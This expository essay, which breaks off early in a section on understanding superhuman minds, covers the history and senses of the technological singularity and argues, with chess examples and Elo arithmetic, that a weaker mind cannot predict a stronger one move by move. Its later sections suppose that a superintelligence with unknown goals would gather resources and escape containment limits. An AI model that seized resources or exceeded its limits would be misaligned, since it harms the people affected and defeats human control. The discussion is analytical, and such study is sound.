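# The technological singularity as a limit of prediction: what the concept means and why its social consequences are hard to foresee

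## Where the term comes from and what it has meant

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point in the future when minds more intelligent than any human begin to drive technical progress and the models people use to predict the future stop working. Vernor Vinge (1944–2024), a mathematician at San Diego State University and science fiction writer, gave the idea this form in a 1983 magazine column and then in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), an essay for a NASA symposium. Other writers have used the word for very fast technical change, the creation of a machine smarter than its makers, a series of machines that each design a better one, or, loosely, the end of the world as people know it. These senses overlap, and many writers switch between them, so much of the dispute over what anyone could know about the time after a singularity arises because people mean different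 things by the word.

### Singularities in mathematics and physics

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function or an equation loses some property that makes it well behaved at all nearby points. The textbook case is 1/x, which has a definite value and changes smoothly everywhere except at zero. As x falls towards zero, 1/x grows past any bound, and at zero it has no value. A function can also have a singularity where its value is finite. The absolute value |x|, which turns −3 into 3 and leaves 3 alone, is finite at every finite x, but its slope is −1 to the left of zero and +1 to the right, and at zero it has a corner and no slope. Someone who had seen only the part to the left of zero and extended it in a straight line would get every value on the right wrong.

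Physicists encountered singularities in general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity as the curvature of space and time. At the centre of a black hole, the curvature grows without limit and the equations can no longer be used to calculate what happens. Most physicists consider this a failure of the theory rather than a fact about nature, and expect that a quantum theory of gravity will be needed there. A black hole's event horizon is the surface from inside which no light or other signal can escape, so an observer outside cannot see the singularity. Writers on technology have used both the failure of the theory and the horizon that blocks the view as metaphors, often without noticing that they are different.

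Vinge used "singularity" mainly to mean a point where a theory breaks down. Replying to critics in 1998, he explained that he had in mind "a place where a smooth simple model fails" and a more complicated description becomes necessary. He did not claim that anything becomes infinite, and he agreed that the word's greatest weakness is its suggestion that something does. In *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005*, Vinge (2005) said the term drew on mathematics for the idea of losing some regularity, and on physics for the idea of a place where the rules change profoundly and what lies beyond is less knowable than what came before.

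This reading answers a common objection, that nothing in nature grows forever. The physicist and novelist Gregory Benford raised it in 1998, arguing that adding a "resistive term" to the equation, some friction or shortage, removes the singularity. Vinge could agree about infinity without changing his claim. He expected the smooth model in which human beings do the inventing to fail, and it can fail while every quantity stays finite. In *An overview of models of technological singularity*, Sandberg complains that the name has led people to assume a mathematical infinity and then dismiss the whole subject as unphysical. He quotes Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette, who fitted such equations to population and economic data. They treat the infinities as idealisations, and as a sign that an abrupt change of regime is near, comparable to the freezing of water.

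### From von Neumann to Vinge

The earliest known use of "singularity" in connection with technology is in an obituary of John von Neumann, a Hungarian-born mathematician and a founder of game theory and modern computing, who died in February 1957. In *John von Neumann*, a memoir for the American Mathematical Society, his friend Stanislaw Ulam (1958) recalls a conversation about the "ever accelerating progress of technology" and changes in how people live. To one or both of them, this acceleration seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not continue in their familiar form. Ulam reports this in a single sentence, without quotation marks, so nobody can tell which of the two men chose the word. When he sent a first draft to J. Robert Oppenheimer, Ulam (1957) admitted that he had written it in haste.

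Both men knew "essential singularity" as a technical term. Near an ordinary infinity, such as that of 1/z at zero, a function at least does something definite: it heads off without bound. Near an essential singularity, such as that of e^(1/z) at zero, it settles on nothing. However small a neighbourhood of zero one picks, the function takes every complex value there except zero itself. Whether von Neumann meant as much as this is anyone's guess, but the term suits a failure of foresight better than it suits a runaway. Ulam adds, a page later, that his friend's enormous knowledge of history shaped his forecasts by "a sort of analytic continuation". That is the procedure by which mathematicians extend a function past the region where they know it, and singularities are what obstruct it. (The forecasts had a mixed record. Most of von Neumann's guesses about the run-up to the Second World War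 and its battles were right, on Ulam's testimony, and the calamity that he thought extremely likely just afterwards did not come.)

The memoir does not connect the remark with thinking machines. Von Neumann's 1955 essay for Fortune magazine, *Can We Survive Technology?*, describes a crisis caused by technology outgrowing a globe that is "undersized and underorganized". In a passage reprinted in the Institute for Advanced Study's *Of Historical Note*, he remarks that even smaller technical changes than those then expected had profoundly altered political and social relationships. He was writing about ordinary technical progress, which was fast and dangerous but still made by people.

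In 1965 the British statistician I. J. Good defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and those could design better ones still. Good wrote that there would "unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'" that left human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would then be the last invention that people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to explain how to keep it under control. He thought it more probable than not that somebody would build one before 2000. Good described a feedback loop but drew no conclusion from it about how much of the future anyone could foresee. Vinge, who quotes him at length, thought Good had captured the essence of the runaway process but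 passed over its most disturbing consequences. Vinge argued that such a machine would not be humankind's tool, any more than humans are the tools of rabbits or chimpanzees.

Vinge himself drew the conclusion about foresight. In a 2001 interview quoted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry, he recalled that the idea came to him on a panel in 1982. He thought that once an intelligence equal to the human one existed, things would very soon be very different, and that the result would be in some sense unknowable because "the creative impetus would not be from us". He put this idea into a piece of about 900 words for the January 1983 issue of Omni, a popular science magazine. His *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* lists it as his "first in-print fling at the Singularity". In it, he predicted that history would reach a transition "as impenetrable as the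 knotted space-time" at a black hole's centre, and that the world would pass far beyond human understanding. He thought this prospect already haunted science fiction writers.

Vinge's 1993 essay developed the column's idea into an argument. It opens by predicting that within thirty years "we will have the technological means to create superhuman intelligence." Vinge expected the human era to end shortly after that. He saw four routes to such an intelligence: computers might become awake and superhumanly intelligent; large networks might "wake up" together with their users; the link between a person and a computer might grow so close that the pair counted as superhuman; or biologists might improve the human brain. He wrote that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

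Vinge expects an upheaval by analogy with evolution. Animals adapt, but mostly no faster than natural selection, which has to try everything out in the world. People can run "what if" experiments in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. Minds that ran such experiments at much higher speeds would be about as far ahead of humans as humans are of other animals. They would also create still more intelligent minds, in even less time. To humans, all the earlier rules would seem to have been thrown away, so Vinge calls this a point where "our old models must be discarded and a new reality rules".

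In that passage, Vinge claims that progress will speed up and that people will not be able to foresee or follow it, but he gives an argument only for the first claim. Faster simulation is a reason to expect faster progress, but fast progress can still be of a familiar kind. For the second claim, he relies on the analogy with animals, and he is candid about this. He says he has "only analogies to point to", chiefly the rise of humankind, when he considers what happens a month or two after the event.

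Vinge differed from von Neumann, who he thought had been describing normal progress. For Vinge, "the superhumanity is the essence of the Singularity", so acceleration alone does not count as one. Without superhuman intelligence, he expected a glut of technical riches that people would never properly absorb. In that scenario, which he took from the biologist Gunther Stent, hardware would stop improving much because people could not automate the design work that further improvement required. This would probably look like a golden age, but it would also be the end of progress.

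### The 1998 symposium

Talk about the idea spread faster than criticism of it. To get some criticism, the economist Robin Hanson invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's concept, according to *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* (Hanson, 1998). Good, Stent, the physicist Freeman Dyson, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky and the economist Hal Varian were invited but did not take part. Thirteen others commented, including Benford, the novelist David Brin, the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Max More, the physicist Michael Nielsen, Anders Sandberg, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Hanson. Vinge answered each of them, and the argument continued from 6 to 20 September 1998 on the Extropians e-mail list, a forum for people who hoped to transcend human limits through technology.

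The replies surprised Vinge because, he wrote, the most common objection he had met until then was that nobody could build a mind equal to a human one. Most of these respondents accepted that such a machine could be built but disputed the claim that superhumans would be unknowable. In response, Vinge reduced his position to two claims. Superhuman intelligence is a plausible outcome if technical progress continues for some more years, and if it exists, it will bring forms of progress that are "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". This is a weaker claim than complete unknowability, though he was still drawn to the stronger one.

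Hanson found the reduced position too loose to argue with. In the exchange that Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) conducted on the list, he complained that many people expect big, fast change but few agree on what it is or why they expect it. He had hoped to fix this by having everyone use Vinge's concept. After Vinge's reply he gave up ("O.K. Uncle"), concluding that by "singularity" Vinge seemed to mean only that big changes will come with superhumans, and that Vinge's dramatic opinions on dates and speed were separate from the concept. The complaint is partly fair. Vinge had answered by ranking scenarios. He thought the most likely was a very hard takeoff, meaning a leap from roughly human to far superhuman intelligence within hours to months. He ranked no singularity at all second, because engineers might never learn to manage complex software. But the claim that progress will become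 less understandable is still one that could be false, even though it includes no measure of how much less.

### Sorting the senses

Bostrom's contribution to the symposium distinguished three things that people call a singularity. *Verticality* is a time at which technology develops extremely fast. *Superintelligence* is the creation of an artificial mind with more than human intelligence. *Unpredictability* is a point beyond which people can predict nothing except perhaps what follows directly from the laws of physics. Vinge seemed to believe in all three, but they are logically independent, and the 1998 commentators provided examples of each without the others.

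Bostrom imagined verticality alone, in a world with no mind above the human level but with mature nanotechnology, in which machines assemble goods molecule by molecule. Progress would be very fast by present standards, but he doubted that it would amount to a singularity, because human engineers would still need years to design complicated machines. Max More described superintelligence alone. A machine might far outthink everyone and still have to wait for experiments, raise money and win the cooperation of slower people and firms, so the world would speed up without a sudden break. The view of Alexander Chislenko, another of the thirteen, involves unpredictability alone. He wrote that nobody has a working model of modern civilisation even now, and that for most people the singularity in this sense has already arrived.

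Bostrom took verticality and superintelligence seriously but doubted unpredictability. He pointed out that unpredictability is a very strong claim, since it says that knowledge of the later world is impossible, not just that people lack it at present. If he is right and the other two things happen, one could say either that there has been no singularity or that there has been one and Vinge was mistaken about its nature. Bostrom rightly called this a purely verbal question, and he thought it a pity that some people had written unpredictability into the definition, where it works as a mental block. Vinge regarded verticality as a plausible side effect of superintelligence, so in his account the new minds come first and the speed follows from them.

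Sandberg, a Swedish researcher who later worked at Oxford, had drawn up a different list, which the Australian writer Damien Broderick reported to the symposium. The *transcension* is the passage of humanity into something else, for example by people copying their minds into computers, enlarging them there and merging with one another until nothing recognisable remains. The *inflexion point* is the moment when progress is fastest and begins to slow. On a smaller scale, mobile phones spread through a country slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as fewer people are left without one. In the simplest equation for such a curve, X′ = r(K − X)X, where X is the level reached, K the ceiling and r a constant, growth is fastest when X is half of K. The *prediction horizon*, or wall, is the date after which an observer can no longer forecast or understand most of what happens. This date depends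 on the observer, so a retired banker may stop understanding a market run by trading programs years before a working trader does.

Sandberg thought the transcension was the most dangerous of these ideas, because it is so overwhelming that discussion tends to stop once someone claims that nobody can know anything about the world afterwards. A prediction horizon, by contrast, means only that the observer cannot foresee what lies beyond it, and does not imply that it will be wonderful.

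Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI who helped to found what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, sorted the arguments rather than the events. Yudkowsky (2007) distinguishes schools of thought, each with a modest core claim and a strong one:

- *Accelerating change.* At the core is the observation that technology feeds on itself, so that the recent past is a poor guide to how much change to expect. In the strong version the curves are smooth enough to date future inventions: one plots the falling price of computation and reads off the year in which a machine will match a brain.
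- *Event horizon.* Every advance so far came from human brains, and a future made by better ones will differ in kind. The strong version holds that such a future is absolutely unpredictable. A forecaster who had the year of the first superhuman machine exactly right would still have no idea what it would do the next morning.
- *Intelligence explosion.* Minds that can improve minds close a loop. In the strong version the loop runs away: a program designs its successor in a year, the successor needs a month for the next, and the series surges far past human ability before it meets a physical limit.

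Yudkowsky observes that the core claims support one another, but the strong claims tend to contradict one another. Anyone who extends today's trend in computer power to 2099, past the arrival of superhuman minds, is predicting what the event-horizon school says nobody can predict. They are also assuming a pace that the explosion school expects such minds to exceed. Yudkowsky names Vinge as the advocate of the event horizon and calls it the original meaning of the term. He is right about the history, but the strong claim goes further than the two sentences Vinge had committed himself to in 1998, and the phrase "less understandable" is closer to the core claim.

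By 2010 Sandberg counted nine meanings in the literature, among them a crisis brought on by growing complexity and literally infinite progress, which few if any people believe in. He thought that most of the usage fell into three groups, and credited Bostrom with having seen them first. The older lists fit those groups fairly well:

| What the word picks out | Bostrom, 1998 | Sandberg, 1998 | Yudkowsky, 2007 |
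|---|---|---|---|
| Fast change | Verticality | Inflexion point | Accelerating change |
| Greater minds | Superintelligence | Transcension | Intelligence explosion |
| The failure of foresight | Unpredictability | Prediction horizon | Event horizon |

The match is loosest in the middle row, because somebody could build one superhuman machine that never improves itself, and people could transcend their present condition without an intelligence explosion. In the bottom row, the authors differ mainly over the extent to which foresight fails.

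### Kurzweil's curve and Vinge's wall

The best-known advocate of accelerating change is Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor whose book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) did more than anything since Vinge's essay to popularise the term. He bases his forecasts on what he calls the law of accelerating returns. As Sandberg summarises it, each stage of an evolutionary process, biological or technical, provides the tools for the next, so the rate of progress rises exponentially. As a technology becomes more effective, it attracts more resources, and the exponent itself rises. Any one method eventually reaches its limits, as the shrinking of transistors must, but a new method then replaces it and the overall growth continues. Kurzweil used such curves to predict human-level machine intelligence by about 2030 and the singularity in 2045.

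Kurzweil thinks the curve makes the future predictable, while Vinge thinks it leads to a point beyond which prediction fails. Their methods are similar up to that point, because Vinge also relied largely on the steady improvement of hardware when he chose his window of 2005 to 2030. They disagree about whether what produced the trend will still exist afterwards, and so about whether the trend can be extrapolated further. A trend in computing power reflects what human engineers, firms and customers did over some decades. If other minds replace the engineers, the trend may or may not continue, and its earlier smoothness is no evidence either way. Kurzweil can answer that his trends have already survived several changes of method, but humans were still doing the inventing through all of those changes.

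### A definition without unpredictability

Academic philosophers mostly ignored the subject until David Chalmers, an Australian philosopher of mind, wrote a long article on it, *The Singularity* (2010). He distinguishes a loose sense of the term, in which ever faster technical change has unpredictable consequences, from a very strict one, in which speed and intelligence go to infinity. To illustrate the strict sense, suppose that a machine slightly better than a human needs two years to build a successor that is 10 per cent more intelligent and twice as fast. That successor builds the next one in a year, which builds another in six months, and so on. The intervals 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … add up to four years, by which time there would have been infinitely many generations. As Chalmers says, the laws of physics rule this out, though they may allow the process to go very far before it stops.

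Chalmers instead takes the core sense to be Good's loop, an intelligence explosion in which each generation of machines designs a more intelligent one. It need not involve growing speed or reach infinity. He sets out the argument in steps, so that an opponent has to say which one is wrong. He argues that there will be AI, meaning artificial intelligence at least equal to an average human's. If there is AI, there will soon after be AI+, which is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. If there is AI+, there will soon after be AI++, or superintelligence, which is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. Chalmers qualifies every step with "absent defeaters", meaning that nothing such as a war, a ban or a lack of interest prevents it. He also measures intelligence by behaviour alone, so the argument does not depend on whether the machines are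 conscious.

None of these premises involves unpredictability. Someone can accept them all and go on to make detailed forecasts about the superintelligent world, or refuse to make any. That is an advantage in a definition, because it leaves open whether the future becomes unknowable. The disadvantage is that "singularity" now means the same as "intelligence explosion", which leaves Vinge's distinctive idea without a name. Bostrom went further in *Superintelligence* (2014). He credits Vinge's essay with starting the popular interest, but he avoids the word because he found it too confused to be useful. Others have kept the older meaning. Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?* includes inherent unpredictability in its definition and treats this as compatible with urgent warnings, since one can be sure that changes will be profound without knowing what they will be.

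### The word in 2025 and 2026

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, brought the term back into general use with his June 2025 essay "The Gentle Singularity". He wrote that humanity was already past the event horizon, that the takeoff had started, and that it was so far much less strange than one might have expected. He described AI tools that help researchers build better AI as a "larval" form of recursive self-improvement, which is an early stage of Good's loop. The rest of the essay describes accelerating change. Altman expected systems capable of novel insights in 2026 and robots able to do tasks in the real world in 2027, and he predicted that in the 2030s people would still love their families, play games and swim in lakes. He wrote that progress may look vertical from below but is "one smooth curve". Vinge had chosen the word "singularity" for the point where such a curve fails,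 while Altman uses the related image of an event horizon and makes dated predictions about what lies beyond it.

Elon Musk, the founder of xAI, went further in January 2026, when he declared on X, the social network he owns, that humanity had entered the singularity. He was replying to a software founder who was amazed at how much programming he had done over the Christmas holidays. The remark makes sense only if "singularity" is used loosely to mean acceleration. A jump in one person's output is evidence of that, but the founder could evidently still follow what his tools were doing.

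Critics have also focused mostly on acceleration. In *More Everything Forever* (2025), Adam Becker, a science journalist with a doctorate in astrophysics, attacks Kurzweil's version, arguing that exponential trends always end, in nature and in industry. This is a serious objection to forecasts that extrapolate a trend to a particular date, including Altman's. It is a much weaker objection to Vinge's argument, which only requires the trend to last until somebody builds a mind better than a human one.

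## Why a weaker mind cannot predict a stronger one move by move

### The wall across the future

Vinge encountered the problem of unpredictability as a fiction writer long before he wrote about it for NASA. Writers of "hard" science fiction try to work out in detail where plausible science and technology might lead. In his 1993 essay, Vinge says these writers had come to feel "an opaque wall across the future". They had once been able to set their fantasies millions of years ahead, and a galactic empire might have seemed the domain of posthuman beings. Now they could not foresee even an interplanetary empire, because superhuman minds seemed likely to arrive first.

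Vinge's story "Bookworm, Run!" is about a chimpanzee with a computer link to its brain. The obvious sequel was about the first human to get such a link. In a passage from one of his books, quoted in LessWrong's *Vinge's Law*, Vinge says he never wrote that sequel but once tried something similar. John W. Campbell, then the most influential editor in science fiction, sent a rejection letter that began, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Vinge concluded that writers should keep superhumans offstage, or show them as children or in disguise. He added an option Campbell had not mentioned, which was to wait until the superhuman was senile.

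Yudkowsky later turned the lesson into a rule he called Vinge's Law, that characters cannot be much smarter than their authors. An author who knew how such a character would think would have to be that smart too. Authors can partly get around this because, as the novelist Larry Niven observed, a character can solve in seconds a puzzle that took the author months. This makes it easier to write what Vinge called weak superhumanity, a human-like mind that runs faster, than strong superhumanity, a mind that is better in kind. In Lightspeed's interview *Vernor Vinge*, he explained that he invented the "zones of thought", regions of the galaxy where superhuman intelligence is physically impossible, to get around the limit that the singularity put on his plots. He thought that Charles Stross had made the most courageous attempt to write through a singularity, in *Accelerando*, which runs from about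 the 2010s to the 2070s. Even Stross, he recalled, did not seriously claim that the last part resembled what would come.

Classics of Science Fiction's *If We Can't Imagine Human Superintelligence Can We Describe It in Fiction* (2025) calls Campbell's verdict silly, because he had published stories about space travel decades before NASA existed and about atomic bombs before 1945. But a writer can put an atomic bomb in a story without knowing how to build one, since the plot needs only the explosion. In the same way, a superhuman character can cure a disease between chapters. When the character has to make a decision on the page, however, the author has to supply it. The blog takes Campbell to have meant that nobody knows what being superintelligent feels like. A stronger version of his point concerns only what the character would do, and we can state it exactly for chess.

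### Deep Blue and its programmers

In 1997 Deep Blue, a chess computer built by IBM, beat the world champion Garry Kasparov by 3½ points to 2½, according to *Chess and Informatics*, a lecture on the history of computer chess. Its programmers could not have done so themselves. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, an entry on a reference site about AI alignment, uses this to make an argument that runs as follows:

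1. Suppose that the programmers could tell, in every position, which move Deep Blue would make.
2. They could then have sat down opposite Kasparov, made those moves, and played as well as Deep Blue.
3. They could not play as well as Deep Blue.
4. So there were positions in which they could not tell which move it would make.

The argument does not depend on a theory of intelligence, but it does depend on the fact that anyone who knows the right chess move can make it. Someone who could predict a champion weightlifter's every movement still could not lift the weight. The argument therefore applies to choices that are hard to find but easy to carry out, such as a chess move, a proof or a business plan, and much less to feats that need a strong body or a large factory.

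The argument shows only that the programmers could not predict the move in some positions. They may have been able to in many others. If one player captures a queen and the other has only one sensible way to recapture, a beginner can often foresee the reply.

Being as good as one's opponent is not enough for exact prediction either. Yudkowsky (2008) points out in *Expected Creative Surprises* that predicting an opponent's every move would also require predicting their oversights, which is a problem of psychology rather than chess. Equally matched players therefore surprise each other all the time. People have always lived among minds whose exact actions they could not predict, so this kind of unpredictability alone cannot make superhuman minds a special case. But a surprise is likely to mean something different when it comes from a stronger opponent.

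As early as 1950, Scientific American's *To Beat a Computer at Chess, Prevent It from Learning* said that a chess machine "might well defeat the program designer", but that the designer could easily weaken its play. Such a designer cannot outplay the machine, and so cannot predict all its moves, but understands it well enough to change how well it plays.

### Sure of the result, unsure of the moves

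Deep Blue's programmers knew that it searched through possible continuations, scored the positions they led to, and picked the move with the best score. They could therefore predict that its moves would tend to lead to winning positions, without knowing which positions or which moves. Arbital calls this *Vingean uncertainty*. As a program gets better, an observer becomes less confident about its exact actions and more confident about their final outcome. On the website for their 2025 book, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make the same point in answer to the question *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?* They say they could not predict the moves that Stockfish 17, a modern chess program, would make against them, but could easily predict that it would win.

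Chess ratings allow a calculation. Under the Elo system, if the weaker player's rating is lower by some gap, that player's expected score per game is

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(gap/400)),

where a win counts as one point and a draw as half a point.

| Rating gap | Calculation | Weaker player's expected score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/(1 + 1) | 0.50 |
| 200 | 1/(1 + 3.16) | 0.24 |
| 400 | 1/(1 + 10) | 0.09 |
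| 800 | 1/(1 + 100) | 0.01 |

A gap of 800 points is realistic, since *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn't need to be)* puts Stockfish at about 3700 and the highest human rating ever at 2882. The formula is crude for gaps this large, but it shows the pattern. An expected score of 0.01 means the weaker player gets about one point in a hundred games. Even if that point came entirely from draws, there would be only about two of them, so someone who always bets on the stronger player would win at least 98 per cent of the time.

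Now suppose the same person tries to predict the stronger player's moves in a 40-move game and has a 90 per cent chance of guessing each one, which is far better than a weak player could do. If the guesses are independent, the chance of getting all 40 right is 0.9^40, or about 1.5 per cent. With a 50 per cent chance on each move, it is about one in a trillion. Even a forecaster who can predict the result with near certainty will therefore almost always get at least one move wrong.

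This confidence comes from the size of the gap in skill. Deep Blue beat Kasparov by a single point over six games, so even someone who understood the program well could not have been very sure of the result beforehand. Deep Blue would almost certainly have beaten an ordinary club player.

### Two kinds of surprise

Yudkowsky uses a thought experiment to show that unpredictable moves differ from random ones, even from the observer's point of view. He is a weak chess player, but if Kasparov has 37 legal moves, he can give each a probability of 1/37. This makes him *well calibrated*, meaning that events to which he gives a certain probability happen about that often, but he learns nothing useful from it. He can do a little better by giving low probabilities to moves that look suicidal.

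Suppose a computer picks each move at random, using the probabilities Yudkowsky would assign to Kasparov's possible moves. Yudkowsky calls this opponent RYK, for "Randomized Yudkowsky-Kasparov". On every turn, his forecast for RYK's move is the same as it would be for Kasparov's, yet he expects to beat RYK easily and lose badly to Kasparov. RYK contains no more chess knowledge than he has, and it plays worse because it often picks a move other than the one he thinks best.

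The difference shows when the opponent makes an unlikely move. Suppose the observer thinks a quiet rook move would give the opponent a 70 per cent chance of winning, and a queen sacrifice only 10 per cent. If RYK sacrifices its queen, the observer has no reason to change the 10 per cent estimate and should expect to win. If Deep Blue does it, its search has rated the sacrifice above the rook move. The rook move may be worse than it looked, but more likely the sacrifice is much better than the observer realised, so the observer should raise the 10 per cent estimate. Arbital connects this with Deep Blue being *instrumentally efficient* compared with the observer, meaning that the observer can never reliably name a better move for it.

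The same probabilities for each move can be consistent with opposite expectations about the outcome of the game because the observer cannot calculate where all the moves lead. Someone with unlimited computing power could follow every line of play to its end and would not need a separate belief about who is the better player.

A reader of *Expected Creative Surprises* objected that a completely random opponent is also unpredictable in its moves and predictable in its results, since it loses. This is true, and a system can also reach a goal reliably by unpredictable steps without being intelligent. Nobody can say exactly when a thermostat will switch the heating on next week, because that depends on the weather and on who opens a window, but the room will probably stay at about 20 degrees. The same is true of any system that corrects its course towards a target and is strong enough to overcome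 the disturbances. To predict the result, the observer also has to know the target, which is on the dial for a thermostat and in the rules for a chess program.

### What the argument leaves open

The Deep Blue argument only rules out exact prediction by someone who has to keep up with the game without help. Deep Blue was a program, so with enough time its programmers could in principle have worked through its calculations by hand and arrived at the same move, although this would have taken impractically long. They could also have run a second copy and used its output to learn the move in advance, without being any better at chess themselves.

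The argument still allows for people to understand a move after seeing it. A player who would never have found a queen sacrifice can often see, a few moves later or after a week of analysis, why it worked. Niven relied on the same extra time when he spent months working out what a character thinks in a few seconds. We cannot tell from the chess argument whether extra time would also be enough with a mind that is better in kind.

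In some domains, a stronger mind has no advantage over a careful weaker one. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, distinguished these from other domains in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). Noughts and crosses has a complete theory, because each player can consider every possibility and prepare a defence against the best replies. A careful child can therefore draw against any opponent. The child may not know which corner the opponent will take, since several moves can be equally good, but no move will turn out to be better than the child thought. Players have no such usable theory for chess, and Wiener thought the same was true of war and business competition.

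Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* calls a problem *rich* if more thinking keeps producing better solutions. Noughts and crosses is not rich, because players can explore it completely. A problem can also be too hard to be rich. When guessing a long random password, for example, only one answer works and every wrong guess looks equally bad, so a brilliant guesser may do no better than a dull one. But Arbital adds that playing noughts and crosses against a human in a real room is as rich a problem as human psychology, because the human might take a bribe or be distracted.

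### Yampolskiy's proof

*Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019) turns the argument into an impossibility proof. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, defines unpredictability as people's inability to "precisely and consistently predict" which specific actions an intelligent system will take to achieve its objectives, even if they know its final goals. He then argues by contradiction. If a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions, that person could make the same decisions and would therefore be as smart as the superintelligence. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, so nobody can accurately predict its decisions.

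This argument extends the Deep Blue argument beyond chess and has the same strengths. If "smarter" means better at making decisions, and if being able to predict a decision is enough to make it, then nobody can foresee every decision of a system that makes better decisions than any person. The argument does not establish how many decisions people will fail to foresee. Someone who predicted 99 out of 100 correctly would still have failed to predict them all.

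The proof also ignores the time and tools that prediction can involve. Suppose a weakly superhuman machine reasons exactly as a bright human does but a million times faster. It is smarter than any person when time is limited. Yet a human with a record of its inputs and enough time might reproduce any one of its decisions, just as Deep Blue's programmers might have done. Someone could also predict the machine by using a copy of it, without becoming as smart as the machine. To rule out these cases, the proof would need a premise about speed and outside help, and would then apply only to unaided people who have to answer in time.

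Yampolskiy accepts much of this. He says that statistical forecasts of an unpredictable system can still be better than random, and that people can typically predict a system's overall behaviour without knowing the intermediate steps. He also mentions two general limits from computer science. Rice's theorem is that no single procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether it will show some non-trivial behaviour. Stephen Wolfram's idea of computational irreducibility is that the only way to find out what some processes do is to run them. But both limits apply to stupid programs as much as to clever ones, so neither is a reason to think that a smarter mind is harder to predict. Yampolskiy also cites work by Israeli and Goldenfeld, who found that some irreducible processes become predictable when one ignores the small details.

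His suggestion that surprise grows in proportion to the difference in intelligence is less convincing. A beginner who spreads her guesses evenly over 37 legal moves will be no more surprised by Stockfish's choice than by Kasparov's. Once she has no idea what a player will do next, a stronger player cannot surprise her more, although the difference in results can keep growing.

People may also fail to predict a system that is not smarter than they are. Windows on Theory, a computer science blog, notes that the creators of systems like AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess and Go, do not fully understand how these systems work and so cannot fully predict their behaviour. A mediocre program that was just as opaque would also be hard to predict, so repeated failure to predict a system does not show that it is smarter than the people observing it.

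Yampolskiy concludes that unpredictability will "forever make 100% safe AI an impossibility". The proof does not establish this, because a system's moves can be unpredictable within limits that are well understood. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, gives the example of a novice playing a strong chess program. The novice cannot imagine everything the program might do on the board, but knows that it will not knock over the pieces. The important question for safety is whether anyone can know such limits for a system that acts in the wider world.

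### From a chess game to a society

In chess, the moves are unpredictable but the result is often close to certain, so unpredictable actions are not enough to make an outcome unpredictable. The strong form of the event-horizon view, as Yudkowsky sets it out, is therefore wrong to conclude from Deep Blue's moves that the future is "absolutely unpredictable". But Vinge's claim was about the future of human affairs, and chess is a poor guide to those because the observer's certainty about chess depends on knowledge that may be missing elsewhere.

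Forecasting that a superintelligence will succeed is most useful when the observer knows its goal. If the goal is unknown, the forecast covers every world that some possible goal would favour, including worlds full of flourishing people and worlds with no people in them. An observer could expect the superintelligence to gather resources, since these help with almost any goal, but would not know how it would finally use them. Arbital suggests inferring an agent's goal from what its past actions have brought about. This can work for a chess program after a few games. It is riskier with a superintelligence when there is only one trial and everyone is affected, because two different goals may call for the same actions for years before they diverge.

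The observer also knows how strong the players are. A weak player cannot tell from the moves alone which of two grandmasters is better, and has to look up their ratings, which summarise hundreds of earlier games. The first superhuman mind would have no such record of running or reshaping a society.

Chess players normally start with equal forces, too. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, estimates AlphaZero's rating at about 3500 and the value of a pawn at about 200 rating points. On those figures, AlphaZero without its queen would play at about 1500, and a grandmaster rated 2500 should beat it reliably. This estimate is rough, since it assumes that each pawn's worth of lost material lowers the rating by the same amount. A smaller handicap may not be enough. In 2020 the chess program Komodo gave the grandmaster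 Hikaru Nakamura a two-pawn advantage and still won. So a forecaster needs to know how large the advantage in intelligence is, how large the disadvantage in resources is, and how to convert one into the other. Nobody has even a rough conversion for politics or war, as chess players do for their game.

Chance also matters more outside the game. No random events affect a chessboard, so a better plan stays better. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* argues that prediction errors build up over time in a noisy and complicated environment, and that extra intelligence has limited benefit past a certain point. If so, a superintelligence might be less able to steer a society than Stockfish is to steer a game. That would limit its power, but observers would also lose their main reason for confidence about the result.

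A correct forecast of the result may still leave out what people want to know. Someone who predicts that Black will win a chess game has ruled out a vast number of final positions, but cannot say whether the pawn in front of White's king will still be on the board. People who ask about life after a singularity mostly want to know about work, families, laws and their own survival. Like the pawn's fate, these may be details that cannot be predicted from knowing who will win.

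The outcome would be even harder to predict if there were several superintelligences with different goals. A strong player can usually beat a much weaker one in many ways, so the result hardly depends on which moves the player chooses, but it does depend on them when two strong players meet. The rating formula gives two equal players an expected score of half a point each per game, and even AlphaZero lost 24 of 1,200 games against Stockfish by the forum post's count. In chess one side's gain is the other's loss, but superintelligences might also bargain, divide the world between them, or form and break alliances, and end up with an arrangement that none of them had wanted. Knowing all their goals would then not be enough to predict the outcome, because it would depend on their particular offers, threats and moves, which a weaker observer cannot reliably foresee.

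## Whether humans could understand superhuman minds

### Predicting and understanding

People can understand a thing without being able to predict it. A double pendulum, one rod hanging from the end of another, obeys equations that physics students can derive. Yet nobody can predict where the lower rod will point a few minutes from now, because an error too small to measure at the start soon grows into a large one. People can also predict things they don't understand, as when a passenger who knows nothing about engines predicts that the bus will start. Michael Nielsen made the first point in the 1998 symposium on Vinge's idea, writing that "understanding does not necessarily imply predictability".

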